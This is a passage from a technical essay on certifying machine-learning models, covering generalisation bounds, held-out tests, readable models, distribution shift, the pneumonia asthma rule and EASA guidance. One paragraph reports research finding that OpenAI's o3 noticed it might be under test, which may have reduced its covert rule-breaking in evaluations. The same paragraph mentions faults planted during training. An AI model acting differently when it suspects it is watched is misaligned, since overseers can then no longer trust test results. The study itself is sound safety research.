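One reply is that a disagreement bound at least limits how often the stand-in's predictions differ from the network's, with a stated confidence and for a stated population. Many explanations come with no such figure. This answers the complaint about unknown accuracy but not the one about features, because two models can agree on most predictions for entirely different reasons. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make the same distinction when they limit faithfulness to predictive behaviour. They found that shuffling the identities of the autoencoder's features greatly increased the loss gap. They treated this as evidence about meaning in their first paper, but in their second they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might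 be just as sensitive to shuffling.

Rudin would ask why the hospital doesn't install the list. If the list is nearly as accurate as the network, it has the better certificate and its reasons are the actual reasons for its predictions. If it is much less accurate, the network's certificate will be poor.

The hospital could also run both models and refer a patient to a doctor whenever they disagree. An automatic prediction would then be wrong only if the list is wrong too, so in the example at most 13.5% of all patients would receive a wrong automatic prediction. This bound needs no added term for disagreement. About 3% of patients would go to a doctor. Each automatic prediction would also actually depend on the list's reasons, although the network could still block a prediction for reasons nobody understands.

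### Networks built to be readable

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, avoid the need for a stand-in by restricting the network itself. Their model, SparXnet, makes predictions of the form

$$F(x) = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\, f_k\Big(\sum_{u=1}^{d} W^k_u x_u\Big).$$

For each $k$, the weights $W^k_u$ are positive and add up to one. Training is meant to push one of them close to one and the others close to zero, so that each $f_k$ receives a single input, such as blood pressure. Each $f_k$ is a neural network, but it turns one number into another, so anyone can plot it as a curve. The prediction is the sum of at most $K$ such curves.

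They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best such model grows as $KL^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $L$ limits how steep the curves may be. The number of weights inside the small networks does not matter, and the number of available inputs $d$ matters only logarithmically. (The printed theorem has the training loss where this conclusion requires the risk, apparently by mistake.)

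Ledent and Liu call the bound non-vacuous compared with standard ones, but they don't calculate it for any data set. With three curves, 20 inputs and every other constant set to 1, their formula gives a bound of about 164 for 100,000 examples, although the largest possible loss is 1. The bound falls below 1 only with more than 20 billion examples.

Still, the structure allows a short description. A developer could replace each curve with a table of 32 steps at 8 bits each. Three curves, the names of their inputs and a constant term would take about 790 bits, which gives an Occam penalty of 5.2 percentage points with 100,000 records. She would have to measure the training error again, as with rounded weights.

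SparXnet had mixed results on accuracy when Ledent and Liu tested it on six data sets covering income, breast cancer, credit risk, customer churn, heart disease and rearrest. It had a higher AUROC than an ordinary neural network on five. But logistic regression, which is even simpler, beat SparXnet on four, including heart disease, where it scored 0.945 against SparXnet's 0.853. Ledent and Liu claim a top-three result on every data set, but SparXnet ranks fourth on heart disease in their own figures.

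They also concede that the weights don't always concentrate on one input, in which case a curve describes a mixture of several. The credit model they use to illustrate readability had an AUROC of 0.82, below both logistic regression (0.85) and SparXnet's average on that task (0.91).

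## Held-out test bounds compared with Occam bounds

A developer can bound a model's risk without knowing the length of its description. She sets aside some labelled cases, trains the model on the rest, and counts its errors on the cases she set aside. The availability of this method is the most serious objection to the fifth premise, that certification needs a guaranteed small gap between training error and risk. An authority wants a limit on the risk itself, and held-out cases provide one for any fixed model, however complex.

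### The bound from fresh cases

Hoeffding's inequality failed for a chosen model because the developer chose and measured it on the same records. If she measures it on $m$ records that played no part in training, the trained model is as fixed as a rule she wrote down in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of those records,

$$R(h) \le \hat R_{\text{test}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

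With 2,000 held-out patients and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. This margin is the same for a ten-weight score and a network with a billion weights, because the formula has no term for the model's description length. The Occam bound gave the ten-weight score, at 168 bits, a margin of 7.7 points from 10,000 training patients, and about 250 held-out patients would give the same margin.

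The held-out bound is the Occam bound for a model with a zero-bit name, computed only on the test records. The developer can assign this name after training, as long as no one has looked at the test records. The Swedish lookup table couldn't have a one-bit name because it depended on the records used in its bound.

For the Swedish mortality network, Holmgren and colleagues set aside 36,214 patients. A held-out test bound from those patients has a margin of 0.6 percentage points on the network's error rate, at any cut-off fixed beforehand. An Occam bound based on compressing the network's middle weights to 4 bits each had a penalty of 28 percentage points, even with five times as many patients.

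Hoeffding's inequality is only an approximation, and a computer can easily do the exact calculation. If the model's risk is $p$, the number of errors $K$ among $m$ independent cases has a binomial distribution. The exact bound is the largest risk that would produce $K$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\bar p(K) = \max\{\,p : P[\,\mathrm{Bin}(m,p) \le K\,] \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The bound fails when the true risk exceeds $\bar p(K)$. A model with that risk would make $K$ or fewer errors with probability below $\delta$. The values of $K$ for which this happens form a lower tail of the error-count distribution, and the whole tail has probability below $\delta$, so the bound fails with probability below $\delta$.

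If the model makes 240 errors on 2,000 patients, an error rate of 12%, the Hoeffding form bounds its risk at 14.7% and the exact form at 13.3%. With no errors, the bounds are 2.7% and 0.15% respectively. The Occam bound for a ten-weight score with a 12% error rate on 10,000 training patients was 17.6%, even in its sharper kl form.

Langford describes the exact bound as essentially perfectly tight and recommends it over the common practice of reporting the error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. That interval can extend below zero, and it has zero width when a model makes no test errors, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is known to be zero.

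### When labelled cases are scarce

Holding out records leaves fewer for training. If the developer holds out a fifth of her records, then at $\delta = 0.05$ the Occam penalty computed from all the records is smaller than the held-out margin only if the model's description has 17 bits or fewer. The number of records cancels out of this comparison, so scarcity alone does not favour the Occam margin. Scarcity does change how much the lost training records hurt the model. Langford notes that for some learning problems, the extra records would reduce the risk from 50% to zero. When he compared the two methods on decision trees, the Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets.

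Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, studied data sets of about 30 to 60 points. They generated 80,000 artificial tasks that each involved separating two classes of points on a line. They then trained neural networks to turn a data set into a classifier, optimising separate versions for the held-out bound and for several PAC-Bayes bounds. No hospital could do this much tuning, but the aim was to find out how tight each bound could be in principle.

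The exact binomial form of the held-out bound was tighter than the best PAC-Bayes bounds, which were slightly tighter than the kl form of the held-out bound. The exact form was tightest with 40% of the points used for training and 60% for testing. For example, with 30 points, 18 of them held out, and one test error, the exact bound at 90% confidence is 20%, while the kl form gives 24%.

Foong and colleagues also proved that part of this disadvantage comes from the way researchers derive PAC-Bayes bounds. Many of these bounds follow from one general theorem, in which the analyst chooses a convex function to compare training error with risk. No choice of function can bring the average bound below a certain expression. When the posterior equals the prior, this expression equals the kl form of the held-out bound, which is looser than the exact form.

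However, the learner with the best certificate had only 40% of the points for training, and its true risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner, which could use all the points.

### Priors trained on part of the data

A developer can also combine the two approaches. A PAC-Bayes bound requires the prior to be independent of the records on which she computes the training error, but the prior may depend on other records. She can therefore split her data in two, train a prior $P_1$ on the first part, and train the final distribution $Q$ on everything. If the second part has $m_2$ records and $\hat R_2(Q)$ is the average error on it, then, in the form that *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

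$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_2(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m_2}}{\delta}}{m_2}.$$

The second part of the data can still be used to improve the model, whereas a held-out set can't. The penalty for changing the model depends only on how far $Q$ moves from $P_1$. If $Q$ doesn't move, the bound is a held-out bound with an extra $\ln(2\sqrt{m_2})$. In the square-root form, this term raises the margin for 2,000 cases from 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) lists as an open question whether PAC-Bayes bounds can be made as tight as the Occam bound, which has no such term.

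Data can inform the prior in other ways. In *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025), each half of the data provides the error rates for models learned on the other half. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) trains the prior on the same records that enter the bound. This is valid, with a correction, if the training method is differentially private, meaning that no single record can change its output much.

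In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a model and to produce a reasonably tight bound on its risk. They trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR10's photographs by minimising PAC-Bayes bounds. The table shows their lowest certificates with a three-layer network for the digits and a 15-layer network for the photographs. These certificates apply to randomised networks.

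| Task and prior | Certified error | Measured test error | Prior network's test error | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random prior | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% | 1.5% |
| Digits, trained prior | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Photographs, prior trained on 70% of the images | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Training the prior greatly improves the certificate, but the final network is then hardly more accurate than the prior network. Most of the learning came from the first part of the data, and the second part served mainly as a test set. For the photographs, the second part had 15,000 images. If the prior network was wrong on 14.9% of them too, an ordinary held-out bound on its error would have been about 15.5%, lower than the self-certified 16.7%.

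The case for self-certification is stronger when data are scarce. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compares self-certified networks with ordinary networks tested on a held-out tenth of the available data. The researchers used four public data sets with between 3,751 and 11,183 records and deleted up to 98% of each. The two kinds of bound were close on the full data sets, but the self-certified bounds were clearly tighter when at least 75% of the records had been deleted. On the smallest samples, 92 records from Spambase and 75 from Bioresponse, the held-out bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the self-certified bounds stayed below 20% for Spambase and below 50% for Bioresponse.

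Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that their result disagrees with that of Foong and colleagues, and suggest that the different data and training methods may explain it. The size of the test set probably matters as well. A tenth of 92 records is about nine, and at their confidence level of 96.5%, even a model that makes no errors on nine cases gets an exact bound of 31% on its error rate. Foong and colleagues got their best held-out bounds by testing on 60% of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with a fifth held out, but that is only about 18 records. They also tried several splits for the prior and kept the one with the best certificate, which strictly requires a union bound over the splits.

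Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches on larger models, the safety judges they certified in 2026. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the resulting bounds with their PAC-Bayes certificates. The PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter by up to 27 points when the held-out fraction was small, although 0.1% of the smallest data set is less than one case. Held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates at about 10% on the two small data sets (roughly 80 and 130 cases) and 1% on Aegis (roughly 290 cases). On BeaverTails, the largest data set, the two never differed by more than three points. For neural networks in general, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from a test set.

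A shortage of labelled cases is therefore a good reason to avoid a held-out test when a developer has only a few dozen records, but rarely when the developer can set aside a few hundred or more.

### Using a test set more than once

The held-out bound applies to one model that the developer fixed before the test. If she instead tries 100 models on the 2,000 test cases and reports the best one, she is again using the same records to choose a model and measure its performance.

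If the developer fixed all 100 models beforehand, a union bound covers them all by raising the margin from 2.7 points to 4.4. But developers usually look at one result before building the next model, so the later models depend on the test data. The margin then depends on how much the authority's answers reveal. If the authority answers each submission with only "pass" or "fail", there are fewer than $2^{100}$ models she could submit in 100 rounds, one for each possible history of earlier answers. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 13.4 points. If the authority reports the exact number of errors, each answer has 2,001 possible values and the margin grows to 43 points.

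A much smaller margin is enough if she has to stop at the first pass. Every further submission then follows an unbroken series of failures, so there are at most 100 possible models and 4.4 points is enough. All these figures assume that she learns about the test cases only through the authority's answers.

These calculations are also Occam bounds, but they assign codewords to histories of answers rather than to models, so they are no tighter for a simple model.

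Bounds that allow for test-set reuse describe the worst case, and the damage in practice may be far smaller. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR10 and ImageNet after years of heavy use of the old ones. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that had done best on the old test sets generally did best on the new ones, so Recht and his colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images and not to reuse. A certifying authority can't rely on that happening again, but it can avoid the problem by using fresh cases for every submission.

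### Bounds before the test and during training

A developer may want a guarantee before anyone runs the test, and aviation guidance has separate objectives for planning and testing. Both bounds can be used for planning because their margins do not depend on the results. Keeping the margin below two percentage points requires about 3,700 held-out patients with the test bound, or about 149,000 training patients with the Occam bound for ten-weight scores.

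The Occam bound gives her an upper limit on the risk of a particular trained model before she uses any test cases. This helps when testing is expensive, because she can go ahead with a model whose bound is already low. A high bound alone isn't a reason to reject a model, since the bound may just be loose.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) points out that a held-out bound can't explain why a model generalises. The limit on the model's risk still holds without that explanation.

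Bounds can also guide training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used certificates instead of a separate validation set to choose their networks' settings, and networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. But minimising a bound can make a network worse. With a random prior, their digit network had a test error of 9.2%, six times that of ordinary training. For a second type of network, giving the PAC-Bayes penalty less weight during training lowered the test error from 5.1% to 3.1% but raised the certificate from 21.7% to 28.2%. A developer who uses a bound in training can still certify the finished model on fresh cases.

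### One failure in a billion

Both methods require impractically many cases when the acceptable failure rate is very low. If a model makes no errors on $m$ fresh cases, the 95% bound on its risk is $\ln 20/m$, or about $3/m$. The Occam bound for a model with no training errors adds the description length to the numerator. The table gives the number of independent, error-free cases that each bound requires at 95% confidence.

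| Highest acceptable failure rate | Fresh test cases, any model | Training cases, 56-bit rule list | Training cases, 168-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,200 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 420,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 42 million | 120 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 42 billion | 120 billion |

In practice, the model has to be much more reliable than the requirement. A model that fails on average once in a billion cases has a 5% chance of getting through three billion test cases without an error. One that is ten times as reliable still has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

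Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were considered for certification. For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate. They argued that running several separately written programs and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation then assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that assumption precisely enough would take as much testing as before.

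Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone with no strong prior opinion about a program, who sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running another $t$ hours without failure. To be confident of much more than that, they would need good reason for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar systems, formal proof and other sources of such confidence, but did not think these could justify claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

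The statistical argument is the same for a learned model, and a short description doesn't help. The 168-bit score needs the same number of cases as a network under the held-out bound, and 40 times that number under the Occam bound.

### TÜV Austria's scheme

When the required failure rate is less demanding, a certifier can base its assessment on held-out tests. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, does this in an audit catalogue it has been developing since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's three central requirements. The developer must define the system's application domain statistically, derive minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis, and show by a statistical test on independent samples that the system meets them.

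The domain definition must describe how the data arise, the technical conditions for recording them, and how to draw a random sample. For example, a system might look for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it would have to get at least 60% of the red parts right to reach 80%. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know how the developer drew the sample.

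The test for an error rate is the exact binomial calculation. Suppose a system has to be more than 90% accurate and gets 94% of the test cases right. With 100 cases it fails, because the lower limit on its accuracy is 88.5% at 95% confidence. With 200 cases the lower limit is 90.4%, so it passes. A system whose true accuracy is 94% would pass with 200 cases only a little more than half the time, so a developer has good reason to collect more.

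When there are several requirements, the scheme uses the union bound to divide the permitted error probability among them. The same rule should apply to a developer who fails with 100 cases, adds another 100 and tries again. Each attempt would then be allowed a 2.5% error probability, and 188 correct out of 200 would no longer be enough, because a system that is only 90% accurate does at least that well 3.2% of the time.

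The scheme also tries to keep the test data independent, and not even the development team may inspect them. Schweighofer and colleagues report that auditors have found developers normalising the data before splitting them, and putting images from one video into both the training and the test set. They also cite a well-known model for detecting pneumonia, whose developers first split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so that the same patients appeared in both sets. Performance fell when the developers corrected this.

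A statistical test is only part of the audit, which also covers security, data protection, monitoring in service and methods for explaining predictions. Engineers at Airbus and their academic partners similarly think that industrial validation usually requires substantially more than an error rate on a test set, so they propose ten steps for validating a network that predicts structural failures in aircraft (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024, *Towards certification*). TÜV Austria's auditors also object when a developer can't explain why she used a deep network where a simpler method would have been enough, although her choice of model doesn't change the number of test cases she needs.

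## What a bound on average error leaves out

The Occam bound and the held-out bound both limit a model's risk, and risk is an average. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes this average out for a fixed model in an aircraft:

$$P[\,f(x) \neq y\,] = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ gives a wrong answer to the input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $P(x)$ is the probability of that input. After training, the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so it will repeat a mistake whenever that input recurs. Only the choice of input is random in the formula. A certified risk of 1% gives no information about which inputs the model gets wrong.

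### When the population changes

Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of every 1,000 patients at the hospital that tested it. At a second hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients are of a kind that the model always gets wrong, and they take the place of 100 patients it would have got right. Its risk rises from 2% to 12%. The total variation distance between two distributions $D$ and $D'$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, and here it is 10 percentage points. Since "the model is wrong" is one such event,

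$$R_{D'}(h) \le R_D(h) + \mathrm{TV}(D, D'),$$

and the example shows that the risk can rise by the full distance. The assumption at fault is that new cases come from the distribution that produced the sample. More patients from the first hospital would not help.

The distance covers outcomes as well as inputs. If a hospital adopts a better treatment, the same kinds of patients may arrive but fewer of them die, so a model that used to predict deaths accurately now predicts too many.

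Changes in the inputs are easier to detect for a sparse model. A score with five yes-or-no inputs can receive only 32 patterns, so a hospital can count how often each one occurs this month and compare the counts with those from the test, without waiting for outcomes. For a network that reads a thousand columns, almost every patient is a new pattern, so counting can't reliably estimate how far the patients have shifted from those in the test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest a warning signal for language models, the number of active features in their autoencoder, which jumped when they fed in random noise. But random noise is much easier to detect than a change in medical practice. Even the score's 32 counts can miss a change in outcomes. If the score leaves out vaccination and a vaccine arrives, the counts may stay the same while the error rate changes.

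### Small groups and single inputs

If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a model that is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else has an average error of 1%. The theorem still holds, but an assessor who assumes the average applies to every group will be badly mistaken about the patients with the disease.

A certifier can ask for a separate bound on the error rate among patients with the disease, but this requires enough of them in the test data. If 1% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 2,000 held-out patients includes about 20 who do. Even if the model makes no mistakes on those 20, the exact upper bound on its error rate for patients with the disease is 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 patients with the disease, again with no mistakes, and therefore a random sample of about 30,000.

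Sparsity can make this problem worse. With a penalty of one percentage point per feature, Ustun and Rudin's SLIM drops a feature that would correct the model's errors on a disease affecting fewer than 1% of patients. But a doctor who reads the scoring system can notice that the disease is missing and ask why.

Patients who die may also be a minority. In the 1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained rule-based models on 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others, of whom 451 died in hospital. They varied the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms that the training method treats as equal to one missed death.

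| Cost ratio | Error rate | Patients labelled low risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 4,305 | 422 |
| 10 | 26.4% | 2,926 | 88 |
| 30 | 55.4% | 1,521 | 15 |

Of the 451 patients who died, the model with the lowest error rate labelled 422 as low risk. An authority that compared bounds on the error rate would have chosen this model. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. The model in the last row achieved that, even though it was wrong about more than half of all patients. An assessor can bound that death rate directly. If the team had fixed the cost ratio before the test, 15 deaths among the 1,521 patients labelled low risk would give an upper limit of about 1.5%.

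In the extreme case, the group is a single input. An input with a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the risk, but someone who wants the model to fail can submit it as often as he likes. His choices then replace $P(x)$. If he can find and produce one input that the model gets wrong, he can raise the model's risk on his inputs to 100%. Image networks are especially vulnerable because changes too small for a person to notice can alter their outputs.

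With a sparse score, an attacker can change only a few inputs, and anyone can calculate how far each one could move the total. However, the same calculation helps applicants who want to cheat. If a published loan score gives two points for three years at the same address, an applicant who is one point short knows that claiming three years would be enough.

### Dependent cases and feedback

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network processes images from a camera on the aircraft, and the system collects the network's outputs for 12 successive images before deciding whether a sign is there. The safety target for missed signs is 2 in 10,000 per flight.

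To see why dependence matters, suppose that the network misses the sign in half of all images and that the system needs to detect it in only one. If the misses were independent, the system would miss about one sign in 4,096, which is close to the target. But if half of the signs are dirty, and the network misses the dirty signs in every image and the clean ones in none, the system misses half of all signs. The error rate per image is 50% in both cases.

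Dependence between test cases also weakens the test. If 2,000 test images come from 20 videos, and the network is either right on every image in a video or wrong on every one, the test effectively has only 20 cases, and the held-out margin grows from 2.7 to 27 percentage points. The calculation is the same for a rule list.

A model's own predictions can also change the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts death for 1,000 patients, of whom 600 would die under ordinary care. Doctors give all of them extra attention, and only 300 die. The model is now wrong about 700 of these patients instead of 400, although it has helped to save 300 lives. A version retrained on the new records will underestimate the risk to such patients under ordinary care. The bound assumes that new outcomes arise in the same way as the old ones, which is no longer true once doctors act on the predictions, even if the model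 is sparse.

### Equal error, different behaviour

Models with the same held-out error can behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues (2020), calls a training method underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models, which developers often treat as interchangeable, could differ considerably on a type of camera missing from the training data, or between patients with different skin types. They found the same problem in linear genetic risk scores, so using a simple model does not prevent it.

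In the pneumonia project, the models disagreed even on the original population. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the same 4,352 test patients. They used each model to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The models had from 10 to more than 600 parameters, excluding one method that stores the whole training set. Cooper and colleagues calculated that establishing a difference between logistic regression and one of the other methods would take about 27,000 to 2.6 million cases.

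Yet the models made different mistakes. Five of them each picked about 30% of the patients as likely survivors. Of the patients picked by at least one model, 31 died. Twelve of those were picked by only one model, and one was picked by all five. This variety among models gives Rudin hope of finding a readable one, but it also means that a model's test error does not show which patients it will fail.

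Someone with access to the training process can deliberately plant a fault that has no visible effect on average error. A model that can tell a test from real use also breaks the sampling assumption, because the test cases then differ from real ones in the feature its behaviour depends on. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a possible case in September 2025. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and this awareness made covert actions less likely, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A five-rule list could behave differently in tests only if one of its rules used something that distinguishes tests from real use, and anyone who read the list could see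 that rule.

### The asthma rule

A bound can also be correct for an outcome that isn't the one that matters. The Florida rule list, for instance, predicts arrests, but a judge may care about crimes. Let $\tilde y$ be the recorded label and $y$ the outcome of real interest. By the same argument as for stand-ins,

$$P[\,h(x) \neq y\,] \le P[\,h(x) \neq \tilde y\,] + P[\,\tilde y \neq y\,].$$

If a model is certified to have an error of at most 12% on the label, and the label differs from the real target in 10% of cases, the model's error on the real target could be as high as 22%. Neither a shorter model description nor a larger sample reduces that 10%.

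The pneumonia researchers faced an especially dangerous version of this problem, because they wanted to know which patients would survive at home but had records only of patients in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues stated that they had to assume patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one at home. They planned to check this assumption with records that included outpatients.

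Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described how the assumption failed. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another it led by about 0.02. The project also tried a rule-based system, which was less accurate but easy to read. On one of the data sets, the system learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

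In the abstract for a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that after the rule turned up, the researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

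The rule was therefore true of the records. A held-out test would have supported it, because the test patients had received the same treatment. In use, however, the model could have advised doctors to send asthmatics home without the care that had made them look safe.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

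Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on one of the project's data sets. It adds up 56 terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph or a heat map. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly higher than those of logistic regression (0.843), random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The graphs again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably for similar reasons. A doctor can delete or redraw any of these graphs without retraining the model.

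Whether the model needs this repair depends on its purpose. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana says the original model is correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A bound computed from the same records would be the same for both purposes.

Reading the model therefore revealed a danger that no bound on its error could have shown. But this check depends on what the reader already knows. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, and a reader might have missed a false pattern that sounded plausible. Caruana and colleagues say that the original project team, which also had readable models, did not recognise the problems with lung disease and chest pain. They also warn against treating the graphs as causal, because adding or removing other features can change them. Size also makes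 a model harder to check. Their model for predicting hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it by showing the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

Someone was able to notice the asthma rule because each rule made sense by itself, not because the model had a short description. The rule-based models that Cooper and colleagues tested averaged 204 rules and about 475 conditions. At ten bits per condition, the Occam penalty for 9,847 training patients is 41 percentage points. Few people could have worked through such a model as a whole.

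### Whether simple models hold up better under change

Some researchers also argue that simple models lose less accuracy when conditions change. Lukas (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Compression* that in fields such as medicine and finance, where patterns in the data keep shifting, a complex model uses its extra capacity to learn patterns that soon disappear.

Lukas compared a neural network with a logistic regression on 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019. The network's AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.760 over time, while the regression's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. On loan records from 2011 to 2016, AUROC fell by 0.039 for a transformer and by 0.020 for boosted trees, but rose by 0.020 for a logistic regression with eight features.

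Lukas considers the model that changes least to be the best. By the more usual standard of accuracy after the change, the intensive care network was still ahead, with a lowest score of 0.740 against the regression's 0.716. The 0.954 is also a training score. If it comes from the same patients the network learned from, part of the drop is ordinary overfitting, which would have appeared on new patients even if nothing had changed. A held-out test from the early years would separate overfitting from the effect of the change.

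Stability matters for certification because an authority relies on a figure measured in the past. The regression's early score predicted its later performance well. A hospital that wants only the best predictions would still choose the network based on these results.

Lukas also reviewed published comparisons from 15 fields and used an index of each field's stability to predict whether simple or complex models would do better. The index was right for 13 fields, including eight of the ten it classed as shifting. Lukas calls the review exploratory and acknowledges that it leaves out fields where complex models clearly win. In one of the two exceptions, a data set on incomes, complex models lost less accuracy than simple ones when the population changed. In the other, psychiatric readmission, the complex model did better on held-out data, but a later analysis found that it relied on administrative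 details such as medication times that followed nurses' shifts. In a simulation in the paper, robustness also fell as capacity grew, but capacity there means the inclusion of misleading features, so the simulation does not test whether other kinds of complexity do any harm.

Other comparisons are mixed too. GFR-10 held up better at new hospitals than the heart-failure transformer did, but the two models predicted different outcomes for different patients. The models that had been more accurate generally remained so on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected.

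A model that uses only a few features can still fail if they are the wrong ones. A model whose only rule is that asthma lowers risk is very simple, but it fails as soon as hospitals stop sending asthmatics to intensive care. In both of Lukas's experiments, the regressions used features chosen for their expert relevance, so they may have been stable because of that choice and not because they were simple. Training the networks on the same few features would help to show which explanation is right.

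## What certifiers ask for, and what inspection and exhaustive checking supply

Whether certification needs a guaranteed small gap, as the fifth premise claims, depends on what authorities ask for. European aviation is a useful case because its guidance mentions generalisation bounds by name. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. It sets out objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval) and suggests ways to meet them. The objectives are not binding, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use.

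### The objectives on generalisation

Under EASA's Objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalisation gap as the absolute difference between the error measured in development and the error expected in operation. The applicant must show that this gap is below some tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$.

The theorems apply only to new cases from the population that supplied the sample, so they do not fully cover error "in operation". EASA addresses this through separate objectives on data, and treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for a bound. One method it suggests is to divide the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is specified to work) into boxes and count the data points in each. With ten operating parameters and ten ranges for each, there are ten billion boxes,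 so nearly all will be empty. Someone must then decide which empty boxes matter, and EASA expects most cases to need extensive expert judgement.

As an example of a bound, EASA gives a formula based on VC dimension:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\mathrm{VC}} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}}.$$

This version leaves out some constants that a rigorous one needs. Even so, with 10,000 records it allows a gap of 18 percentage points for a five-rule list whose VC dimension is 56, compared with 4.6 from counting bits. If the VC dimension of the Swedish mortality network were only 10,586, the number of weights in its middle, the formula would allow a gap of 45 points with all 181,075 patients.

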